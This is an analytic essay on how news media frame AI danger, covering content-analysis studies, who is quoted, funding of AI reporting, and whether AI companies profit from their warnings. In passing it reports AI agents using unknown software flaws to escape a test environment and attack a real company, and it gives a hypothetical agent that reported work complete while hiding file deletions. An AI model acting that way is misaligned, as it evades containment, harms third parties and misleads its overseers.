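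Piper and Pearman asked two language models for the moral of each article and then for a few keywords that summed it up. "Greed" and "exploitation" were among the keywords that most distinguished North American articles from those of China, India and the Middle East. These words suggest that someone in the stories is behaving badly for gain, but they don't show whether this is an AI developer, an employer who replaces staff or a fraudster with a cloned voice. Both words may also be rare among the North American keywords, even if they are rarer elsewhere.

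The charge of exaggeration appeared before 2023, but it concerned claims about what AI could do, not claims about its danger. Vicsek and colleagues quote a June 2022 Washington Post article in which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who later criticised the pause letter, urged reporters not to fall for systems "hyped by corporations that benefit from misleading the public". A few other articles in the sample noted that hype helps attract capital.

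### Who gets to speak?

Communication researchers say people have "standing" when the news quotes them or presents them as entitled to speak on an issue, not just as people others discuss. In 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute called British coverage of AI an "industry-led debate" because business voices dominated it.

Zai and colleagues expected to find the same in their four countries, but did not quite find it. Their coders recorded every frame in each article and who used it. Journalists, writing in their own voice, accounted for 62.6 percent of the frames. People from business accounted for 13.4 percent, scientists for 11.5, non-scientific experts for 6.3 and politicians for 3.2, while interest groups and ordinary citizens accounted for very few. Excluding journalists, business narrowly leads science, with about 36 percent of the remaining frames to about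 31 percent.

Business people and politicians were the most enthusiastic about AI. Civil society speakers were the most critical, and their sweeping predictions about AI leaned towards the apocalyptic. Zai and colleagues put citizens, interest groups and non-scientific experts, such as digital rights advocates, in the civil society group.

Vicsek and colleagues counted articles instead of frames. Many articles cite several kinds of source, so the rows below overlap.

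| Source cited in the article | Articles (of 208) | Mostly about costs | Mostly about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Expert or researcher outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Government or politician | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Activist | 8 | 88% | 13% |

People from companies appeared in three of every four articles, and activists in one of every 26. Vicsek and colleagues also checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, which university researchers can have as well as company employees. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71 percent stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake or nobody at all.

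Sources may set the tone of a story, but a reporter who is planning a critical story will also look for critics, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. Some reporters plainly didn't take their tone from their sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38 percent at the New York Times still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent at the Wall Street Journal.

These counts all date from a time when people at AI companies were mostly praising their products. Since the spring of 2023, some of the same people have been warning of extinction, so a quotation from a chief executive is no longer a sign that an article is positive about AI. Neither Allaham and colleagues nor Piper and Pearman counted sources, so the five studies contain no figures on who was quoted after November 2022.

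### Why human coders and software disagree

Zai and colleagues coded the same newspapers by hand and by computer. For the hand coding, eleven coders completed training and test rounds, then read each article for interpretations of AI and assigned each interpretation to a frame: progress, economic consequences, technical uncertainty, ethics, public accountability, or "boon and bane", which covers AI as salvation and AI as doom. Where the frame allowed it, they also noted whether the position was for or against AI. Agreement between coders was 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

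The automated version began with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Zai and colleagues used a kind that also separates positive, negative and neutral wording, and set it to find 100 topics. Because the model does not identify frames, two of the researchers looked at the 15 most characteristic words of each topic and decided which frame it resembled. They classed a topic with the words "firm", "investor", "boom", "venture" and "nvidia" as economic optimism. To find speakers, a second program picked out names that were the subject of a sentence, the researchers sorted these into types, and the software counted how often each type occurred.

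Human coders and software analysed the same newspapers, and both found the progress frame most often (35.5 percent by hand, 29.6 by software) and the ethics frame least. But within the progress and economic frames, the human coders found mostly favourable positions, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The human coders also attributed 3 percent of the voices to politicians and 63 percent to journalists, while the software attributed 33 percent to politicians and 15 percent to journalists.

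Zai and colleagues attribute the gap in speakers to what the software can detect. Reporters rarely name themselves in their own articles, so the program misses them. Politicians appear with names and titles, and the program counts them even when they are not speaking. It would count "The president visited a chip factory" as a political voice in the debate, although the president had said nothing about AI. The gap in tone has a similar cause, because the topic model registers words without their context. An article about software that helps doctors find deadly tumours contains many grim words, but a human reader would take it as good news about AI. The hand-coded figures are the better measure of who gets quoted.

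(Zai and colleagues also report a statistical test that found no significant difference between the two sets of speakers. The printed result, a chi-square of 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom, would in fact be highly significant, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.)

The newer studies use large language models, which process whole passages and should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they introduce other errors. The coefficients in the appendix to Piper and Pearman's study imply that, with the same prompt, Gemini produced a cautionary keyword for about 65 percent of the North American articles on AI and GPT-4o for about 48 percent. A study that used only one of them could have reported that most of these articles were cautionary or that most were not, depending on the model.

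### Is the coverage mostly positive or mostly cautionary?

Older studies tend to describe AI coverage as positive. Nguyen and Hekman found that before ChatGPT, English-language media wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, although they became more critical during the 2010s. Chuan and colleagues, who studied American newspapers in 2019, also found that the negative share grew as coverage increased. Several newer studies use words like "cautious" and "cautionary", but the two descriptions conflict less than they seem to.

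Whether coverage counts as cautious depends largely on how researchers define caution. Vicsek and colleagues call the tone of the three dailies cautious because grand promises were rare and writers more often expressed disappointment with AI, although 46 percent of the articles stressed benefits and 37 percent stressed costs. Piper and Pearman count an article as cautionary if its keywords include any of 13 words such as "risk", "safety", "trust" or "responsibility". The list does not include "greed", and a story that praises a company for handling data responsibly could count as cautionary.

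Three rough measures of critical coverage give similar figures. In the three US dailies, 37 percent of articles were mostly about costs. In the 27-country sample, 38 percent reported at least one harm. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative. These figures measure different things, so their similarity may be partly luck, but none suggests that news about AI was mainly negative.

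Whether coverage appears to stress benefits or costs depends heavily on which newspapers are sampled. The Wall Street Journal supplied nearly half of the articles in the sample of Vicsek and colleagues, and 58 percent of its articles stressed benefits, compared with 29 percent at the Washington Post. Excluding the Journal reverses the overall result, with about 46 percent of the remaining articles stressing costs and 34 percent stressing benefits.

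Coverage also varies by region. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were. They think most of the difference reflects a general habit of North American journalism. As evidence, they scored a comparison group of articles that were not mainly about AI. In North America, this group was even more negative than the AI articles, at 41 percent. However, the prompts in their appendix contain questions about how the story represents AI, which make little sense for an article on another subject. If the models were given those questions for both groups, the 41 percent is weak evidence about North American news in general.

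The evidence is mixed on how coverage changed after ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues cite some studies that found more emphasis on risk afterwards and a preprint that found positive coverage was still more common than negative coverage. None of the five studies uses the same measure of tone to compare coverage before and after the release.

### How could a study compare the two framings?

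None of these studies reports coding whether articles attribute danger to company motives or to model behaviour. Researchers could do this by building on Entman's four functions of framing and coding each claim about danger separately, since one article may contain several. For each claim, they would record the speaker, the stated cause, the person or thing blamed, and the proposed remedy. They would also record whether the speaker works for the company, competes with it or campaigns against it.

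The causes would include the four in the table about the accountancy firm. Coders would need a fifth option for claims that give no cause, such as the 2023 extinction statement.

Coders would also need to be able to choose two categories, because a sentence such as "The company rushed out a model that lied to its testers" contains both a charge of recklessness and a description of a deceitful machine. Anthropomorphic language (wording such as "lied" or "wanted", which gives a system human traits) should have its own code, because a reporter may use it out of habit while explaining an ordinary fault. Headlines should be coded separately from their articles, because the two can identify different sources of danger, as they did in the Independent's report on GPT-2.

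If about 7 percent of articles that report harms mention existential risk, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 14 that do. The team would therefore have to select articles about the relevant dangers first, label several hundred by hand, and only then use a language model to label the rest. It would also have to publish the model's error rate for each code. GPT-4o was poor at spotting concentrated power, and a model with the same weakness would make reporters seem to blame companies less often than they do.

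## What pushes journalists towards one framing or the other?

Few reporters can test a frontier model before its release or spend a week reading the research behind a claim about one. So reporters rely on people who have, many of whom work for a developer or take money from someone with a view on AI risk. Some of the resulting pressures favour stories about what a model did, and others favour stories about who profits.

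### Access to unreleased models

Developers hold nearly all the data on models they haven't released, and some of the strongest models never reach the public in full. Anthropic gave its cybersecurity model Mythos only to a limited group of partners, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which draws on CNBC. To check what such a model did, a reporter can ask the developer or an outside evaluator to whom the developer gave access.

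Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what those evaluators publish, for fear of losing trade secrets, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' October 2026 article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its talks and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information. But another source told Reuters that what a company considers secret can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

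A reporter in this position can repeat the developer's account, which produces a story about model behaviour as the company describes it, or distrust the account and write about why the company published it. Neither story requires anyone to check the test. OpenAI's embargoed briefing on GPT-2 led to both kinds of article in 2019. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

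### Desks, readers and deadlines

The framing depends a lot on which desk gets the story. Canadian outlets generally cover AI more as business news than as science and technology, according to research reviewed in Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The Tarbell Center (2025), a nonprofit that pays for AI reporting, argues that even a technology desk that follows AI closely will put model releases and funding deals ahead of longer trends. A business reporter who receives a safety report will probably ask what it means for the share price, while a science reporter will probably ask how often the researchers repeated the test. This comparison is a guess based on what each desk normally covers, not a measured difference.

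Alarming stories about AI attract readers. According to Freethink, Steve Rose of the Guardian wrote in 2023 that his article on worst-case AI scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Ian Hogarth's essay on slowing the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. These are the writers' own figures for single articles, but they suggest why an editor would want another story about AI escaping control.

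Another news value, accountability, favours companies as the subject. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". Journalists can hold a chief executive to account more easily than a training error. In October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which they considered intimidation. The story was worth reporting, and its conflict, named company and surprising contrast with OpenAI's stated mission to benefit humanity made it much easier to tell than a change in a model's failure rate.

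Deadlines make checking harder. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that coverage lacks follow-up reporting, such as on whether a product worked or solved a problem. Reporters have often moved on to the next launch by the time anyone could answer. Steve Inskeep, an experienced NPR host, said in *'Machine Gods' explores the latest developments in the world of AI* (2026) that understanding AI and explaining it to laymen is "extraordinarily difficult".

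Live interviews leave journalists the least time to check a claim. On 9 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was "not unreasonable". Hubinger had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. According to an October 2026 essay in Prospect, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." There was no test a producer could have looked up to confirm or refute the figure, but Derbyshire could have asked Hinton how anyone arrives at such a number.

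### Complaints from opposite sides

Prospect quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, objecting to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says reporters believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, but ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". The essay makes a similar complaint that few journalists covering Jacob Coxon's resignation asked where his and Hubinger's claims came from.

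The podcast hosts Casey Newton and Kevin Roose take nearly the opposite view. Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing Machine Gods*, argue that those who now warn of catastrophe have a long record of being right on many points. They add that sceptics have interests too, since an academic who has spent a career on a different approach to AI may be inclined to think the industry has taken a wrong turn. (Their own podcast has a grant from the Tarbell Center, and Newton's fiancé works for Anthropic.)

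Insiders have seen models that outsiders haven't, so they are useful sources on what those models do. But this access doesn't make them good at estimating the probability of extinction, or give them special knowledge of labour markets or electricity grids. Bender's complaint is therefore most convincing as a demand that reporters quote people with expertise in the specific claim.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the independent researcher who wrote the Freethink essay, says reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without mentioning two overlapping movements behind many of them. Rationalists, who gathered around the LessWrong forum, try to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many give AI risk a high priority. Weiss-Blatt also wants readers to know about the donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the investor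 Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Her example is the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and had received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

Bender and Weiss-Blatt both want reporters to ask where a warning comes from, but Bender worries about the industry's power, while Weiss-Blatt worries about a movement that wants to stop the industry from building. A safety researcher at Anthropic could raise either concern, so a reporter would have to check that researcher's shareholdings and affiliations.

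Safety researchers complain that reporters judge technical findings without reading them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, implied this in a comment on the Tarbell Center's fundraising page. He wrote that reporters from its programme had read the paper before calling, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he dealt with. The centre says that many journalists doubt the risks because few have engaged deeply with the evidence. A reporter who knows only who published a paper can easily dismiss it as public relations without reading it.

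Weiss-Blatt could reply that Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, and that Tarbell depends on the network she describes. Hobbhahn could reply that a list of donors doesn't show whether an experiment was sound. Weiss-Blatt's essay is weakest here, because she calls the doom scenarios "riddled with holes" but describes the network instead of explaining what the holes are. Reporters can use funding to decide which claims need a second opinion, but someone still has to read the paper to judge whether those claims hold up.

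### Who pays for AI reporting

Tarbell is the clearest case of a funder with a known view on AI risk. It pays early-career reporters up to $70,000 for a year that includes nine months in a newsroom. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages Moskovitz's giving. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

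The reporter on NBC's subpoena story was a Tarbell fellow, paid in part by the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had privately complained to NBC about who paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a note disclosing the connection. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said it was "telling" that OpenAI attacked the reporting's independence instead of answering its findings. But OpenAI had a point about disclosure, because readers of a story about how a company treats its critics would want to know that one of those critics helps pay the reporter.

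In October 2026 Tarbell promised to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods* and $250,000 for NPR's "Power and Influence" desk to cover how AI affects politics and money. These figures come from *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a trade summary drafted with AI and edited by people.

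Other foundations, with different priorities, also pay for AI coverage. According to Causeartist, the fund Humanity AI gave $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center, which supports reporters who investigate how companies and governments use AI. The fund's backers include the MacArthur and Ford foundations, and it also supports the institute Timnit Gebru founded. Humanity AI's stated concerns include workers' rights and democratic institutions, and are closer to Bender's concerns than to Hobbhahn's.

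AI companies give newsrooms more money than Tarbell does. OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI promised another $10 million, half of it in product credits, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Tofel, who used to run the business side of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, suspects that OpenAI hopes to market its products and perhaps weaken support for regulation. He has consulted for two of the organisations that pass the money on. OpenAI also bought TBPN, a friendly technology talk show, in April 2026 and promised to respect its editorial independence (Futrelle, 2026, *The AI Sector’s Crass Bid for Media Domination*).

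Publishers also have commercial dealings with AI companies. Some license their articles to them, and part of the payment is often cheap access to the companies' models, according to Digiday's *Tech credits count for (some) compensation in publishers’ AI deals*. The best-known deal is the one OpenAI signed in May 2024 with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal.

Others have sued. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million since 2023 on its copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Renton Reporter's *Local newspapers’ AI lawsuit is a righteous battle* (2026). That opinion column accuses AI platforms of "peddling more stolen goods than a seedy pawnshop" and supports a newer suit, which 35 publishers of about 400 local papers filed on 24 June 2026. The technology companies say the law allows them to collect facts from the web, according to Straight Arrow's *Small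 newspapers take on Big Tech in AI battle*.

### Does the money change the stories?

The payments, the lawsuits and OpenAI's complaint are well documented. Evidence that any of them changed an article is much thinner.

The Washington Examiner reviewed stories by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It did not compare them with stories by other reporters on the same desks. It also counted subjects such as deepfakes and data centres' energy use as evidence of the donors' influence, although plenty of reporters with no grant write about those. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows. Tani mentions fellows' stories that were positive about AI and others that criticised Anthropic, but he still advises editors to think twice. (Semafor, his employer,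 briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement before publishing any of the fellow's work.)

Funders can influence coverage without editing drafts, by choosing which reporters and subjects to support. Tarbell's 2026 list of six areas for reporting grants began with accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). So donors who fear the models also fund stories about corporate conduct, not only stories about model behaviour.

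Company money is also suspected of influencing coverage, but in the opposite direction. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis calls AI companies' media deals "pure lobbying", The Decoder reports. The Pulitzer Center observes that technology firms' earlier funding often went to regions where they faced the most pressure from regulators. That pattern is some evidence of the firms' motives, but it doesn't show that the funding had the effect they wanted.

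The lawsuits give some publishers a reason to portray AI companies as greedy, and the licensing deals give others a reason to criticise them less. But these incentives poorly explain why Vicsek and colleagues found the Wall Street Journal much more favourable to AI than the New York Times in articles from 2021 and 2022, before the Times sued and News Corp signed its deal. A better test would compare each newspaper's coverage before and after its own deal or lawsuit, using papers that had neither as a control.

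### Guidance on wording and disclosure

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, has warned since 2023 against language that gives AI systems human characteristics. AP Stylebook's *AI* explains that the systems have no thoughts or feelings, though their responses can give that impression. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* also tells reporters to avoid gendered pronouns for the systems and to remember that the people who build them have "their own human biases and aims". This advice discourages reporters from portraying a machine as having its own aims and directs their attention to its makers.

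*AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) summarises the entry on "AI agent" added in the May 2026 edition. The entry describes an agent as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and AP asks writers to explain what the agent is for. The words "on behalf of" are useful because they prompt reporters to say whose agent it was. Weiss-Blatt would avoid even "behaves". That seems too strict, since engineers use the word of bridges and metals without implying that they have motives.

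Rules on disclosure mostly concern the journalist's own interests. Transformer, an AI publication that Tarbell runs, bars reporters whose spouses work for an AI company from covering that company directly, but lets them cover its competitors if the article discloses the connection (*Editorial standards and ethics*, 2025). Newton follows a looser rule. In NPR's *What the midterms could change about AI Policy* (2026), he told listeners about his fiancé's job and then joined a discussion of how election results might affect the AI companies. Mother Jones' *The race to stop AI's threats to democracy* (2025) disclosed its publisher's lawsuit against OpenAI in the introduction to an interview about the company's power. Tofel wants newsrooms that build AI tools with an AI company's money to name the company, even when the money came through an intermediary.

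Less of this guidance covers the interests of the people reporters quote. Weiss-Blatt's questions come closest, because she wants every story about out-of-control AI to say who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. In the invented case of the accountancy firm, a reporter who followed the AP's advice would replace "the agent lied about the files" with "the agent reported that the job was complete and did not mention the deletions". If the reporter also followed Weiss-Blatt's advice, the story would add that the chief executive who warned about powerful agents was about to sell shares in the company that made this agent.

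## Do AI companies gain by warning that AI is dangerous?

The chief executive in the accountancy case warned about powerful AI agents just before selling shares in the company that made them. Similarly, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in an initial public offering (IPO) that raised $81.3 billion, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

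Critics who accuse an AI company of exaggerating claim both that the company gains from its warning and that the warning overstates the danger. They often argue for the first claim and assume the second. Even the first is hard to establish, because a warning could benefit the company in several ways, and we would expect different evidence for each.

### Four ways a warning could pay

One way AI companies could gain is through their share price. Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. If AI can end civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell's Teapot* accuses chief executives of keeping investors "enthralled" with predictions that nobody can falsify, from mass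 unemployment to human extinction. Fortune (2025) reported that many AI researchers also saw company leaders' claims about imminent human-level AI as marketing spin that helped to justify enormous investments.

Warnings also invite regulation, and a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up cannot. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) says that when AI executives call for regulation, people start to suspect that they want it in order to raise their rivals' costs.

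*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, makes the fullest case that AI companies' warnings are a distraction. Kayser-Bril begins with the American tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. He notes that even nuclear power companies always played down the risk of a catastrophe. AI companies, he argues, instead talk up disasters that may happen one day, which makes the harms already happening look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have built.

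Kayser-Bril supports this with a timeline. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In 2023, while European politicians were negotiating a law on problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, executives began to warn of extinction. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the law.

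The timeline fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the retreat. The law passed in 2024 with its rules on discrimination and other present harms largely in place, and those who later pushed to weaken it cited competitiveness, not extinction. Kayser-Bril also concedes that a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza is unlikely, and that executives probably just noticed that the message worked. He doesn't discuss the possibility that AI executives may talk about catastrophe, as cigarette executives never did, because many of them believe in it.

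Admitting dangers can also build trust. In a Straits Times column on the "dark art" of AI marketing, Parmy Olson cites research going back to the 1940s which found that arguments are more persuasive when the speaker admits their weaknesses, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. The State of AI, a website on the AI business, applies this to company warnings, arguing that a firm that soberly describes its own dangers sounds more honest than one that shouts about benefits like a seller.

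These mechanisms can conflict, though critics tend to list them together as if each strengthened the others. A company trying to distract politicians from regulating has little reason to invite regulation as well, unless the new rules would replace more troublesome ones. A warning frightening enough to impress an investor may also put off a hospital that is deciding whether to buy.

### The charge from Washington and from a rival

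In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of AI.

A year later Sacks made a different complaint. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sacks said the IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). In November he argued that Anthropic was racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone. This is close to the recklessness charge. It fits awkwardly with his earlier complaint that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of self-improving AI, because racing towards it is mainly a problem if it is dangerous.

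In April 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's publicity for its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos Preview, "fear-based marketing". Altman knows how AI companies sell, so his opinion has some value, but he also had a competing product and had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. OpenAI later restricted access to its strongest cybersecurity tools through the Daybreak programme.

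### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. It said the model was too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple and Amazon, so they could repair their software first. It called the repair effort Project Glasswing.

Olson's column interprets the announcement as marketing. She points to the slick video that came with it, the approaching IPO, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, which she thinks did little except make people more curious about the company. Many readers also drew the comparison with GPT-2. In a discussion of the BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* on the forum Hacker News, one of the first comments said that everyone should have learned from GPT-2 that such claims were pure fear-mongering.

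But Olson also calls Anthropic's evidence "unsettling", and she admits that outsiders can hardly judge how much the company exaggerated without access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests frontier models, did have access and ran its own evaluation that month. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no human defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

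These results answer part of the charge by showing that Mythos Preview was not an ordinary model, contrary to what the GPT-2 comparison suggests. AI agents also soon used similar skills outside simulations. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts that by July, OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown software flaws to get out of a test environment and attack a real company. But the institute could not test whether general release would have caused a disaster, because that depends on what attackers and defenders would have done. It also could not test why Anthropic made a video, and a company can restrict a dangerous product for good reasons while also enjoying the publicity.

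Olson is more sceptical of Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. She cites a survey of 6,000 executives, published in March 2026, in which 90 percent of businesses reported that AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years. The survey covers the past, so it can't refute a forecast. But critics should still examine each warning separately, because a company might describe its model's hacking skills accurately and overstate how many jobs will disappear.

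### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post said that talk of AI killing everyone was "not a marketing stunt". He wrote that, on the contrary, many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press and admit their fears in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated this passage into Turkish.

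Reporters soon asked about Coxon's money. Mills (2026) interviewed him for Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own their first shares, and Coxon left after four, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He said that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of rivals, but that he worried about where competition would lead.

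Some outlets treated the shares Coxon lost as proof that he meant what he said. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasted him with researchers who had cashed out before raising the alarm, and concluded that each such sacrifice makes the warnings harder to dismiss. Others questioned his motives or found weaknesses in his message. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026) described it as a "pitch" for government regulation. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had failed to say what anyone should do about the threat. Jones called the episode criti-hype and said that Coxon had offered no evidence and little detail. But the same essay calls the existential threat "very real", citing rogue AI that builds biological weapons or attacks infrastructure. Jones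 mainly objects to big round numbers presented without an argument.

Coxon's lost shares make it unlikely that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value, but they are weak evidence that his former managers are sincere, and they don't show that AI will kill anyone. His remark about private conversations is a better test of whether companies exaggerate the danger for gain. If they did, their leaders should sound calmer in private than in public, but Coxon says they sound more afraid. Although this is one person's testimony, Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported at least part of it. He replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

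In Serazio's view, a warning can be sincere and still work as a sales pitch. No discovery about Coxon's motives could disprove this, because it is a claim about the effect of warnings, namely that they help to sell AI. Anyone who wants to defend it has to look at prices and sales.

### Did valuations and sales follow the warnings?

Anthropic's value rose while its warnings grew louder. Investors valued it at $300 billion in December 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) reported that the figure had reached $965 billion by May 2026, more than OpenAI's $852 billion. At the November offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock awards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared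 gains since* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its value. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reported that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that much of it came from customers who pay for help with coding. This twelvefold rise in revenue can explain the fivefold rise in value without any effect from warnings about extinction. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

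The timing doesn't support the charge very well either. Public alarm peaked in September. In early October people were discussing a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, but by the time of the sale the figure had fallen by a quarter. HeadTopics attributes the fall to a general slide in AI stocks, as investors wondered whether the heavy spending would pay off.

Days after Coxon's post, Altman said that an OpenAI IPO in 2026 would be inadvisable and cited growing concern about AI safety, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026). The headline credits a 27-year-old's tweet with delaying a trillion-dollar share sale, though the article acknowledges that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway. If concern about AI safety did delay the sale, it cost the company money, at least for a while.

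SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is a rough comparison. It sold shares in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, higher than Anthropic's, and its prospectus had far fewer pages on risk. But SpaceX also launches rockets, so it is unclear how much of that valuation was for AI.

Researchers can now check whether Anthropic's shares move differently from other technology stocks on days when its executives issue a warning. Nobody could run this test, the most obvious one, until November 2026, because no stand-alone frontier developer had a daily share price. Serazio could rightly object that a sales pitch works over years and won't show up in a single day's trading, but such a slow effect is also very hard to separate from the effect of better products.

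There is stronger evidence that a reputation for care helps sales, which is a different claim. Amodei himself says that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its safety work, because businesses want models that they can control and understand, Semafor reported. A bank might well choose a supplier for that reason without giving extinction a thought. (Amodei has an obvious interest in telling investors that safety and profit go together.)

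Anthropic has also lost a customer because of its caution. The company refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute was over terms of use, not warnings, so it is weak evidence on whether extinction talk sells, but it is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's safety positions are free advertising.

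### Did the warnings bring convenient rules?

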